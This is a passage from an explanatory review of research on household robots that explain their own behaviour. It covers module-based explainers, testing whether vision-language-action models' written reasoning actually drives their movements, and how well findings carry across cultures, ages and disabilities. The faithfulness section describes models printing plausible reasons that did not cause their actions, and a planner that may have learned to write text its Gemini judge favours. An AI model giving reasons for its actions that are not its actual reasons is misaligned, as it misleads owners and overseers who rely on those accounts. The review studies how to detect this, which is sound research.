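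When someone asks a question, HEXAR first checks the robot's latest plan. If the plan was invalid or one of its steps failed, HEXAR uses the explainer for the module responsible. If nothing failed, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

Love and colleagues devised 20 situations that might call for an explanation. In 18 of them, something went wrong or worked badly. They caused these faults deliberately, for instance by putting obstacles in the robot's way, shortening a time limit or inserting a bad plan. They ran each situation with three versions of the task in a studio apartment and asked three questions about each run, from the vague "What happened?" to specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?" This gave 180 explanations per method.

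The HEXAR paper compares the system with two alternatives that used the same information. In one, a single language model read all the logs. In the other, all five explainers answered every question and a language model merged their answers.

| Result | HEXAR | One model reads all logs | All five explainers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
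| Accurate: true cause, nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The two alternatives were about equally accurate, but the single model often missed the cause, while the merged answers usually included it and added something untrue.

In one situation, the robot didn't bring a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which switches off autonomous navigation. HEXAR's answer gave only that reason. The merged answer also wrongly blamed the plan, claiming that the robot had tried to go to the living room without first collecting the coffee from the kitchen. An owner who believed this might keep rewording the instruction when they only had to unplug the robot.

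The false statement came from consulting an explainer that had no relevant information. Love and colleagues found that the planner's explainer often introduced problems that didn't exist, and the merging model passed them on. That model was instructed to keep only relevant information, but a faulty plan seems relevant when a coffee is missing. HEXAR avoided the error by not consulting the planner's explainer about a navigation failure. Much of its advantage over the merged answers may therefore come from one unreliable explainer. The experiment used a fairly small language model that runs on a home computer's graphics card, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

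Irrelevant text can also distract a language model from a correct answer it already has, which may be closer to what happened when one model read all the logs. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), adding a strongly distracting passage next to the right one cut the accuracy of several models by 6 to 11 percentage points. The text doesn't have to suggest a rival answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" weakened small open models' support for "Berlin". RACCOON showed a similar pattern on a robot. When its language model received summaries from every source instead of a selected few, answers took 9.35 seconds instead of 3.99 and were less often truthful, although the truthfulness comparison used only 12 questions.

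HEXAR chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. In the one exception, the plan to deliver a book left out the trip to the living room, and someone asked why the robot hadn't gone there. The question sounded like it was about navigation, so HEXAR used the navigation explainer, which replied that it didn't have enough information. Failing this way is fairly harmless because the reply, though uninformative, doesn't mislead the owner.

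The leftover cup would be harder for HEXAR to explain. If the camera missed the cup, every step of the plan would succeed, so HEXAR's first check would find nothing wrong. The planner's explainer could detect that the plan left out the cup, but none of the five explainers covers object recognition, so HEXAR couldn't trace the omission to the camera. A designer could add an explainer for the camera, but would have to foresee the need for one. This also wouldn't work for a robot run by a single vision-language-action model, which has no separate modules.

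Some failures also have two causes. A robot might approach someone badly because it has misjudged its own position, and then get no help because the person refuses. The version of HEXAR that Love and colleagues tested chooses only one explainer, so it would probably report only one of the causes. Its design allows for several explainers, but a language model then has to merge their answers, and that step produced the false statements about the coffee.

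These results come from one robot in one apartment, with five modules that depended on each other relatively little. Three of the researchers judged the explanations independently, without knowing which method had produced each one. They disagreed on only about 1% of the judgements, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely. But the research team had also defined the correct cause for each situation, and no outside users took part. The 93% therefore shows that the answers contained the expected cause and nothing the judges considered false, but it doesn't show that an owner would understand the answers or make better decisions with them.

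### Answers from a formal description of what the robot knows

Another way to prevent invented facts is to have a logic program choose the content of an answer and use a language model only to improve the wording. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) did this with an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a robot's domain and how they relate. The robot stores facts such as "plan X has a cost of 0" and "plan Y has a cost of 3". The program applies a rule that the plan with the lower cost is cheaper and infers that X is cheaper than Y. It then strings the relevant facts together, and a language model rewrites the result in shorter, simpler language.

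The researchers recorded 18 runs of a robot arm and one person inspecting a tray of 12 computer-drive cases, then compared every pair of runs, for a total of 153 comparisons. At the highest level of detail, the program's text averaged 1,789 words, which would take about 12 minutes to listen to. The language model cut it to 132 words, and at the lowest level of detail it cut 28 words to 19.

The system can also tell people whether a run was normal. It classes a value, such as the run's duration, as typical if it falls within the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of past runs. An owner who asks why clearing the table took so long could learn that tonight's run was unusual and that the robot had asked for help three times. HEXAR explains one event at a time, so it would be less suited to this question.

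The weak point is the rewriting, because the logic program guarantees that its text follows from the stored facts, but nothing guarantees that the language model preserves them. To check, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues counted the words the two texts shared, leaving out very common ones, and found an average similarity above 0.7, where 1 is identical. But "X is cheaper than Y" and "Y is cheaper than X" contain the same words, so this measure can't detect a reversed comparison. Love and colleagues had people check each explanation for false statements, which is slower but much more convincing. In the study by Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, one rewritten explanation was 941 words long and harder to read than the original, and answers took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which is a long wait in a conversation. They did not test the explanations on users.

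*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes scheduling software that divides the work similarly. A language model translates the user's question into a formal one, a planning program calculates the answer, and a language model puts the answer into words. For example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the match and the cooking clash. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the program works out that the match has to be dropped. A robot with a planner could use this method for some "what if" questions, because the program calculates the consequences of a change instead of looking for them in a log.

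### Telling people what they can say

Fouilhé and colleagues also found that people can't always simply ask for what they need. In a pilot study, people without specialist knowledge often struggled to think of questions. They asked only a narrow range of them and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended, so the researchers added a feature that suggests questions. The participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study had no such difficulty, but unlike a robot's owner at home, they were instructed and paid to write questions.

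A robot can help by telling people what it can understand. Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, tested this with a humanoid robot waiter in a laboratory kitchen. They recruited 120 people, assigned each to one of three versions of the robot, and analysed the results of 113. When it noticed a misunderstanding, the first version only apologised, while the second also told the guest what it had heard and what it had expected. The third began by describing what it could do and warning that it might misunderstand. Guests rated the robot after their first conversation.

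| When the robot explained its abilities | Enjoyment, 1 to 5 | Would use it again, 1 to 5 | Ease of use, 1 to 5 | Trust in its performance, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.34 | 3.48 | 3.74 | 4.59 |
| After a problem | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.88 | 4.74 |
| At the start | 3.93 | 4.00 | 3.87 | 4.83 |

Compared with never explaining, explaining at the start significantly increased enjoyment and willingness to use the robot again, but not ease of use or trust. Guests who heard the introduction also spoke more as they would to a human waiter. In the first conversation they averaged 4.6 words at a time, compared with 3.9 for guests whose robot only apologised, and across all three conversations they gave fewer one-word replies.

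A robot that explains itself only after a problem has to notice the problem first, so it gives no explanation when it fails to hear the user at all. It can also draw attention to errors that don't matter. For example, when one guest asked for quick service, the speech recognition added the words "find 500". The robot promised to hurry but then asked what "find 500" meant.

The introduction also seemed to change how people dealt with failure. Reimann and colleagues looked at the five lowest-rated interactions for each version. When the robot didn't hear them, guests who had heard the introduction repeated themselves, often with visible frustration. Guests of the robot that only apologised looked confused and waited. Repeating yourself is more useful than waiting, even if it isn't more enjoyable. Speech recognition was poor throughout, and the robot missed about a tenth of what people said,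 so a robot with better hearing might benefit less from a warning.

Ratings of the introduction dropped sharply among people who described themselves as extremely familiar with social robots, but this group had at most three people. They may have disliked hearing the same introduction before every interaction. A home robot could give the introduction once and repeat it only when someone new speaks to the robot or its abilities change.

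This robot took orders and did not answer questions about its own behaviour, and the study didn't test whether guests ended up with an accurate idea of what it could do. A few suggested questions would probably still help new owners, who might otherwise ask only about simple facts of what happened. Makers could start with questions about the possible problems that Wachowiak and colleagues' participants rated most important, such as what the robot does when it drops something. They should only suggest questions that the robot has the data to answer.

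## Is the robot's account of itself true?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can print "The cup is full, so I will leave it" before the robot's arm moves on to the next plate. This may not be why the arm left the cup, though the owner will probably assume it is. The model learned to produce both sentences and movements from examples, and it may have learned them more or less separately. If those examples contained hardly any clear glasses, the arm might skip every clear glass, full or empty, while the model prints a sensible reason each time.

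HEXAR's answers were accurate 93% of the time, but it could use logs from separate modules. With a vision-language-action model (VLA), researchers have to run experiments to find out whether the text it produced was related to the robot's movement.

### Helpful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to write about drinks might make a network better at detecting them, and so better at clearing tables, even if its movements never depend on what it writes.

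It is also easy to mistake agreement between a robot's statements and its actions for evidence that the actions depend on the statements. A passenger who announces each turn just before the driver makes it will always be right, but the car would go the same way if the passenger kept quiet. Similarly, a robot that prints "I will leave the cup" and then leaves it has shown only that its statement matches its action. To test dependence, a researcher has to change the statement and see whether the arm does something else.

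Some robots' accounts don't even agree with what they do. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated arm that had to put soup and butter in a basket. Its written plan was to pick up the soup, but it picked up the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. Wu and colleagues call this gap a lack of faithfulness, using "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the plan and the outcome.

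An owner can see this kind of failure because the wrong object is in the gripper. It is much harder to notice when a robot did what it said it would, but not for the reason it gave.

### A chain from the camera to the movement

Foutter and colleagues give faithfulness a formal definition, using self-driving cars as their example. They picture the model's work as a chain:

1. The observation (o) consists of camera images and the car's current motion.
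2. The scene description (z₁) states what is there, such as a fallen tree in the lane.
3. The justification (z₂) gives a reason to act, such as a clear lane alongside.
4. The decision (z₃) names a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes.
5. The action (a) is a series of points for the car to drive through.

In a perfectly faithful model, each step depends only on the step before it:

P(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = P(z₁ | o) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₂) × P(a | z₃)

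The observation appears only in the first term on the right. The scene can therefore affect the car's path only through the text.

This leads to an intervention test, in which a researcher overwrites one step and lets the later ones follow from it. For the decision, the requirement is

P(a | do(z₃ = "turn right"), o) = P(a | z₃ = "turn right")

where "do" means that the researcher set the value. If the model had decided to keep its lane and the researcher changes this to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn. The camera image must not pull it back into the lane. Foutter and colleagues call a model mechanistically faithful if it passes this test at every step.

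This definition is probably too strict for a robot arm. "Pick up the blue cup" doesn't specify where the cup is, so the arm's movement must also depend on the camera image. A more realistic definition would require the text to determine what the robot does and the image to determine how it does it.

Foutter and colleagues consider the intervention test impractical to use directly in training. They replace it with five consistency checks, which need only the observation, the text and the action. The table applies them to the cup.

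| Steps compared | Question about the leftover cup |
|---|---|
| Observation and description | Does the camera image show a full cup? |
| Description and justification | Is a full cup a good reason to worry about spills? |
| Justification and decision | Does the worry about spills support leaving the cup? |
| Decision and action | Does the arm leave the cup? |
| Justification and action | Does the arm also avoid knocking the cup over? |

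The reasoning passes only if every answer is yes. Foutter and colleagues argue that a mechanistically faithful model would always pass if the checks were perfect. But an unfaithful model can also pass. Suppose the arm skips all clear glasses, and this one is full. All five answers would be yes, even though the drink did not affect the arm's choice.

The first check can also reject a faithful explanation. If the robot mistakes an empty cup for a full one in its camera image and leaves it for that reason, the text gives the robot's actual reason even though it describes the cup incorrectly. The argument that faithful models always pass seems to rely on accurate perception.

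### Training a driving model to be consistent

Developers often train a reasoning VLA in two stages. The model first imitates examples, then practises and earns rewards for good actions. To see whether the second stage improves the reasoning too, Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed and whether each text fitted the scene. The researchers then compared each version's planned path with an expert's.

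The rewarded version often planned better paths even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse. Its sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its reasoning had also improved, so the two weren't entirely unrelated. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive. The comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning text influenced the path, because nobody edited the text.

Next they built Pinocchio, a critic model that applies each of the five checks. They trained it on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check. They then trained a driving planner on scenes from the United States, with rewards for both accurate paths and passing Pinocchio's checks. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where path error is the average distance from the expert's path.

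| What the training rewarded | Passed all five checks | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reasoning similar to an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are the percentage-point differences between the last row and the two above it. These are gains in consistency, a weaker property than faithfulness as Foutter and colleagues define it. Gemini also judged the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to write text that Gemini rates favourably. Even so, the 18-point gain came with very little loss of accuracy.

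The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 of the German scenes. The new planner wrote about the hazard and planned a matching response in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore a difference between about five successes and three.

A less prominent result from the same test seems more important. The new planner's path was a suitable response to the hazard in 31.8% of cases, but its path and text were both suitable only about a quarter as often. So when the planner chose a sensible path, its written reasoning usually didn't properly account for that choice. The planner trained only for accurate paths made the opposite error in one scene, where it wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

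All these tests used recorded driving scenes, so a planned path never changed what the car encountered next. A driving decision also comes from a short list of manoeuvres, whereas a robot clearing a table has to choose among objects, grips and places to put things. The results are a reason to try the same training on a home robot, but they don't show that it would work there.

### What happens when researchers change the text

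One way to test dependence is to cut the reasoning short. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, made a robot arm's model act after only the first i steps of its reasoning, then compared the result with the action it chose after all of them:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

Here A is the action after the full reasoning, Aᵢ is the action after i steps, and the right-hand side adds up the absolute differences between them. A large AFᵢ (action faithfulness) means that the missing steps mattered.

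The value was notably low when the model wrote no reasoning at all, so the model could choose nearly the same action without the text. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because they built the model from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. The measure has a weakness, though, because half-finished text may simply confuse the network, and AFᵢ doesn't show whether the action changed in the direction that the missing words implied.

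Replacing the text with different text is more informative. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a driving model at the carmaker Li Auto reasoning that didn't fit the scene, while keeping the camera images the same. The model's score for choosing the right direction fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. It fell to 16.8% when they used the model's own reasoning but reversed the direction words, so the model was following the text's conclusion. But when the same model had to plan an exact path to a target, the mismatched reasoning raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. How much the text matters can therefore depend on the task, even within one model.

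In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast between a car and a robot arm. They used a second model to detect and correct faulty reasoning as the first model wrote it. In the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the corrected model wrote more than twice as many statements about braking and slowed down more after them. Its collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

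The arm's model, DeepThinkVLA, also wrote better reasoning after correction. Its statements about whether it was holding an object were correct 69.3% of the time before correction and 90.2% after. But its success rate over 1,509 simulated tasks barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%.

Karnik and colleagues checked whether the gripper moved as the robot's uncorrected text said it would. It did so for 9.0% of the stated intentions to grasp or release, moved the opposite way for 14.9%, and barely moved for the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may not be errors, since the robot can state an intention to grasp while its arm is still approaching the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. After a stated intention to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

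They also gave the arm different text in 100 tasks.

| Text the arm received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own reasoning with the action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No reasoning | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a real effect of up to about ten points. Changing or removing the text altered the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, so the text did influence the arm. But those changes had no clear relation to what the words meant, so a person reading this robot's reasoning would have learned very little about what it was going to do.

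Another experiment on the same model seems at first to contradict this. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong object, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instruction but supplied the reasoning the model would have written for the right one, its success rate rose to 59.3%.

The results probably differ because the two experiments left the arm with different information. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the arm could get the goal from there and ignore the reasoning. In the other experiment, only the reasoning still contained the right goal. The arm can evidently use its written reasoning when it has no other source for the goal, so a single test isn't enough to label a robot faithful or unfaithful.

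### Testing the reason for the leftover cup

The same approach can test the home robot's claim that it left the cup because the cup was full. The simplest test is to remove the stated reason and see whether the robot still leaves the cup. Anyone can do this by pouring away the drink, putting the cup back in the same place and letting the robot try again. The maker can also leave the drink in the cup and delete the sentence stating the reason before the network chooses its movement.

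| Cup emptied | Sentence deleted, cup still full | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes it | Robot takes it | The drink mattered, and it affected the arm through the sentence |
| Robot takes it | Robot leaves it | The drink mattered, but the arm didn't need the sentence |
| Robot leaves it | Robot takes it | The arm follows the sentence, but the sentence doesn't depend on the drink |
| Robot leaves it | Robot leaves it | Something else was enough to make the robot leave the cup |

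The sentence in the second row fails the test of dependence but is still useful, because an owner who believes it will correctly expect the robot to take the cup once it is empty. That is probably good enough for most household questions, but it won't help someone who wants to correct the robot by editing its reasoning, because the edit would have no effect.

The third row is more worrying. The network might print "full" for every clear glass and then act on that text. It would pass a test that only checked whether the arm followed the printed reasoning, but the owner would get a false reason whenever the glass wasn't full.

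The last row doesn't quite prove that the explanation was false, because the cup might be both full and out of reach, and either reason would be enough on its own. The DeepThinkVLA experiments show that a second source of information can easily hide the influence of the first. It would therefore make sense to put the cup within easy reach and clear away anything blocking it before testing the effect of the drink.

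One attempt wouldn't be enough, because a robot's movements vary a little even when nothing relevant has changed. The tester should repeat each condition and include a change that ought to make no difference, such as moving a fork. If the robot takes the cup as often after someone moves the fork as after someone empties the cup, the drink wasn't the reason.

### Training robots to give faithful reasons

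One remedy is to train the model so that its reasoning and actions are connected. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepThinkVLA* that imitating examples of reasoning wasn't enough. When they changed how the robot's movements played out, the success rate of a model trained that way fell by 32.0 points, almost the same as the 31.6-point drop for a model with no reasoning. They therefore added rewards for completing the task, to tie the reasoning to the result.

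Karnik and colleagues tested the version trained with these rewards, and its gripper still rarely followed the text. This isn't very surprising, because a reward for completing the task doesn't train a network to use its reasoning if it can complete the task without it.

Rewarding better explanations has a similar limit. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, training raised agreement between the stated reason and the correct one from 0.378 to 0.474. The paper notes that this doesn't show that the stated reason is the model's actual reason. Pinocchio's rewards are more demanding because they also compare the text with the action, but they are still based on agreement. A maker who trains a robot this way would need to run the intervention test afterwards.

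Wu and colleagues made a robot's actions follow its written plan without retraining. Their model proposes ten possible movements, a simulator predicts the result of each, and a second model picks one whose result matches the plan. A different plan would therefore lead to a different movement. But the method can't show that the reasons behind the plan are true, and using it in a home would require a good simulation of whatever is on the table.

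A more basic problem is that robots often perform better when they act before writing out their reasoning. Lin and colleagues trained OpenVLA in three ways on simulated household tasks. It succeeded 62.0% of the time with no reasoning, 67.1% when it reasoned before acting, and 69.2% when it acted first and explained afterwards. Wulff and colleagues had found a similarly small advantage when their model produced its movement codes before its sentence. An explanation written after an action cannot have caused it, and although the explanation may be accurate, nothing in the design ensures that it is.

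*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a model that learns from written reasoning during training but normally skips it when acting. Without writing out any reasoning, it completed 86.9% of tasks on a demanding simulated test, a record at the time.

Speed is another reason to leave out the text. Duan and colleagues' original reasoning model took about five seconds per step. Their fastest version took 0.7 seconds, partly because it updated its reasoning in the background while the arm kept moving. Its actions also generally depended less on the text. Other designs replace words with internal numbers. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) reports that this cut computing time by up to 90%. In *Think Less, Act Early* (2026), a model with internal reasoning succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 78.8% for one that had to cut its written reasoning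 short to act equally fast. A maker choosing on performance alone would have little reason to keep the readable version.

### Reading the network's internal states

If the text is missing or can't be trusted, researchers can try to examine the network itself. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small formula that estimates a fact, such as whether the gripper is closed, from the network's internal numbers. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used such formulas to recover information about the robot's state and actions in four VLAs, and changed the robot's behaviour by adjusting the numbers the formulas identified. Intervening on the network's internal states in this way gives much stronger evidence than a correlation. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) had already changed a physical arm's behaviour in a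 similar way in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*.

A probe can only find what the researcher thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to find patterns that nobody specified in advance. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that almost every internal number is active at almost every moment, and that no single one stands for something like the gripper holding a bowl. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, which it learns by being trained to rebuild the original numbers. The one in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) has 2,048 patterns, of which at most 64 can be active at once. The researchers trained it on 500 attempts at robot tasks to look for patterns that accompany success or failure.

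Someone still has to work out what each pattern means. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares patterns with events in the robot's recorded behaviour, but warns against assuming that the patterns will be clean or carry over to new situations. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) separates patterns that occur across many attempts, such as one for lifting, from memorised ones tied to a particular object or training episode. For example, a pattern that seems to mean "full cup" might mean only one glass on one table.

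Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the robot used it. The probes in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) could recover the network's link between words and objects more than 99% of the time, yet the researchers concluded that the problem they were studying arose later, in the part that produces movements. A technician who found "full cup" inside the home robot's network, like the owner reading the sentence, wouldn't know whether it had affected the arm's movement. To find out, the technician would have to change that information in the network and see whether the arm behaved differently.

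This research is very new. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) found no earlier study that had systematically examined how different changes to an instruction's wording affect a VLA's internal computation. For now, these methods are more useful to makers looking for faults than to owners with questions about their robots.

### Keeping robots modular

The remaining option is to build robots with less to decode. A modular robot's planner receives a list of objects and rules, so a technician can perform the intervention test in a few minutes by removing the rule about full cups and running the planner again.

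The usual objection to modular robots is that they handle fewer tasks. According to the survey *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025), errors can also build up from one module to the next, a problem that a single network largely avoids. In the assembly competition described in *RoCo Challenge at AAAI 2026* (2026), the leading teams mainly used vision-language-action models (VLAs), which the organisers found more resilient than "brittle" modular pipelines.

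*GeoMind* (2026) tested VLAs and modular systems on the same tasks, which required spatial understanding, and both had low success rates. According to the paper, the comparison wasn't fully controlled. The modular systems also used large vision-language models to identify objects and choose targets. If such a model writes that it skipped the cup because the cup was full, that explanation is open to the same doubt as a VLA's, but it is easier to test because the model's output goes to the next program in readable form.

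A compromise is to have one network write short instructions and another carry them out. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* describes these instructions as a natural source of interpretability. They would be especially informative if the second network received only the current instruction and the camera image, because it couldn't then rely on the owner's original request, as DeepThinkVLA apparently did. The instruction "pick up the plate" would have to influence which object the arm reached for, and anyone could test this by changing "plate" to "cup".

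This would make the robot's account of what it is doing much more trustworthy, but not necessarily its account of why, because the first network could still skip the cup for one reason and write down another. For a home robot that has to explain its choices, the safest design at present is probably to keep the rules and the list of objects in readable form and use a VLA only for the movements. The owner could then check the robot's answer about the full cup, though perhaps not its answer about why the arm gripped a plate by its edge.

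## Do findings hold for other people and places?

A robot's explanation of why it left a cup can be true and still help only some of the people who hear it. The maker of a kitchen robot may be relying on an experiment that used different people, a different task and a different robot body, and that took place in a laboratory over a single session. Any of these five differences could keep the result from holding in someone's kitchen.

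How well people understand a robot may change from one setting to another even if the benefit of an explanation doesn't, and vice versa. Suppose people in a laboratory predict a robot's next action correctly 50% of the time without an explanation and 70% of the time with one. In a noisy kitchen, both figures might be lower, at 35% and 55%, but the explanation would still add 20 percentage points. People who have lived with the robot at home for a year might reach 70% with or without an explanation, so the explanation would add nothing. Researchers can't detect this difference without a comparison group that gets no explanation.

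### What each view needs to be true

The case for required disclosures depends on some explanations working for most people, though not equally well for everyone. A regulator who requires a "why" button needs to know that it helps most owners and seriously misleads very few. *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* (2022) gives one reason for optimism: an explanation that people with no knowledge of robots can follow should also make sense to people who know more. That seems right, although experienced users may learn nothing new from such an explanation.

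Mazzola and colleagues want simplified explanations for everyday users and detailed ones for developers. Tailoring like this is only worthwhile if different people do best with different explanations, the differences are large, and the robot can detect them. An explanation can help one group much more than another and still be the best one for both. Suppose it raises correct predictions by 25 points among younger owners and by 5 among older ones. If every alternative helps both groups less, the robot should give everyone the same explanation.

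Supporters of readable movement expect people in new settings to understand a reaching arm more easily than a coloured light. This may not hold for unfamiliar robot bodies, since five people gave five different predictions of how the robot HERB would reach. Supporters of robots that answer questions expect people to reveal what they need by asking, which only works if people do ask.

### Who takes part in the experiments

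*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies from the leading conference on human-robot interaction, covering 2006 to 2022. Fewer than a third reported where they took place. Of the 272 locations listed, 203 (74.6%) were in Western countries. The United States accounted for 112 and Japan for 42, while China and India had one each. Among studies that clearly reported education, nearly nine in ten had highly educated participants. Of the 391 studies that gave participants' average age, about a third had an average of 24 or younger.

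The "WEIRD" in the review's title stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) found a similar pattern in 206 studies that tested explanations of AI decisions on people. Only 107 reported the participants' country or region, and 87 of those had only WEIRD participants. Seventy-five of the 107 papers still drew conclusions about "users", "people" or some other unrestricted group, and 63 of those 75 had tested only WEIRD participants. Papers with broader conclusions did not have noticeably more diverse samples.

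Peters and Carman's search ended in July 2022, so newer studies may have broader samples. A narrow sample also doesn't show that a result fails elsewhere. An effect found among American students might be just as strong among Indian grandparents, but researchers need to test this.

### Culture

Findings may differ between cultures. Peters and Carman summarise psychological research in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by internal factors such as beliefs or character, while participants in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often pointed to social roles, norms or circumstances. For example, someone might say that a nurse is helping a patient because she is kind (character) or because it is her job (social role).

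A robot could explain the leftover cup by referring to its internal state ("I thought the cup was still full") or to a social rule ("In this house, full cups stay on the table"). Nearly 90% of the studies that Peters and Carman reviewed tested explanations based on an AI system's internal workings. None compared how people respond to the two kinds of explanation, so the prediction that they would suit different cultures remained untested. The prediction also assumes that people want a machine's behaviour explained in the same way as a person's.

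Studies have found cultural differences in other reactions to robots. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) cites one in which German participants preferred a robot to express disagreement explicitly, while Chinese participants preferred it to be indirect. To suit these preferences, a robot might correct a German participant by saying "No, the cup is full" and a Chinese participant by saying "There may still be some tea in it."

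The same paper cites two studies that are hard to reconcile. In one, Americans liked robots more when they looked more human, while Japanese participants liked them less. In the other, a more human look made Americans less comfortable but did not have this effect on Japanese participants. The studies measured different things, liking and comfort, and may have used different robots. Still, a maker who set a robot's manner by nationality could choose opposite settings depending on which study they had read. Peters and Carman warn that dividing the world into two kinds of culture risks stereotyping people, since any country contains a wide range of both kinds.

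### Age and personality

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested whether personal characteristics predict how well people understand an AI system. They asked 149 people, aged 18 to 67, to check online comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The system highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each label. Participants then answered 12 questions about how the system worked, worth up to 15 points in total.

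Gender and previous experience with AI made no significant difference to scores. Older people scored about two points lower for every 30 years of age. Of five personality traits, only openness to new ideas was significantly linked to understanding, and more open people scored slightly lower. Age, gender and experience together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that ordinary users may be much more alike than different. Love and colleagues, who favour tailored explanations, cite the study when they warn against "over-personalising" with unimportant details.

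This is evidence against building a robot that adapts to its owner's personality, but it doesn't settle whether explanations help people of all ages equally. Every participant saw the explanations, so the study couldn't measure how much they helped. Older people might also have scored two points lower without them, in which case the gain would be the same at every age. The sample left out people over 67, who are among the most likely users of care robots, and included few people with much experience of AI. Participants also judged text on a screen, which is very different from watching a robot arm reach across a table.

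### Disability and neurodivergence

Only 39 of the 827 studies reviewed in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* directly reported participants' disability status, and some of those only said that participants were healthy or able-bodied. Many other studies assumed that people could see a video, hear a robot's voice or walk beside it. The review identified 12 studies that were developing technology for disabled people and would have benefited from including them.

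These figures show how rarely researchers could have noticed a difference, but not how large the differences are. Some differences are obvious in advance, such as a deaf owner's need for text instead of speech, but others can only be found by experiment. For example, an autistic owner might want a more literal explanation than other people do, or more warning before the robot changes its plan, or neither. A designer who guesses may build a stereotype into the robot.

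Studies with disabled users also need to record which mistakes users make, because some are more dangerous than others. Someone who controls a wheelchair-mounted arm has to know whether it is about to move towards their face, and may not be able to push it away. An average gain of 20 points would help them little if the remaining mistakes were about that movement.

### When people want an explanation

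The situation seems to matter more than the person. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos and rated how they would like the robot to respond afterwards. It could explain why it had acted as it did, for instance, or apologise or ask for help. The study's data release, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), names the videos, which fall into seven types of situation:

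- success
- an error, such as a failed grasp
- an inability, such as an object too high to reach
- a poor choice, such as an inefficient path
- breaking a social norm, such as coming too close
- uncertainty about a place or a path
- unforeseen circumstances

An explanation of why the robot had acted that way was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except success. That exception is consistent with the survey about household robots, in which people gave why-questions low ratings and the videos mostly showed successes. The other responses were useful in far fewer situations. People's desire for an explanation differed significantly between situations, but the researchers found no significant link between people's preferred responses and personal factors such as their general attitude to robots. A study of this size could easily miss a correlation weaker than about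 0.2, so weak links may exist.

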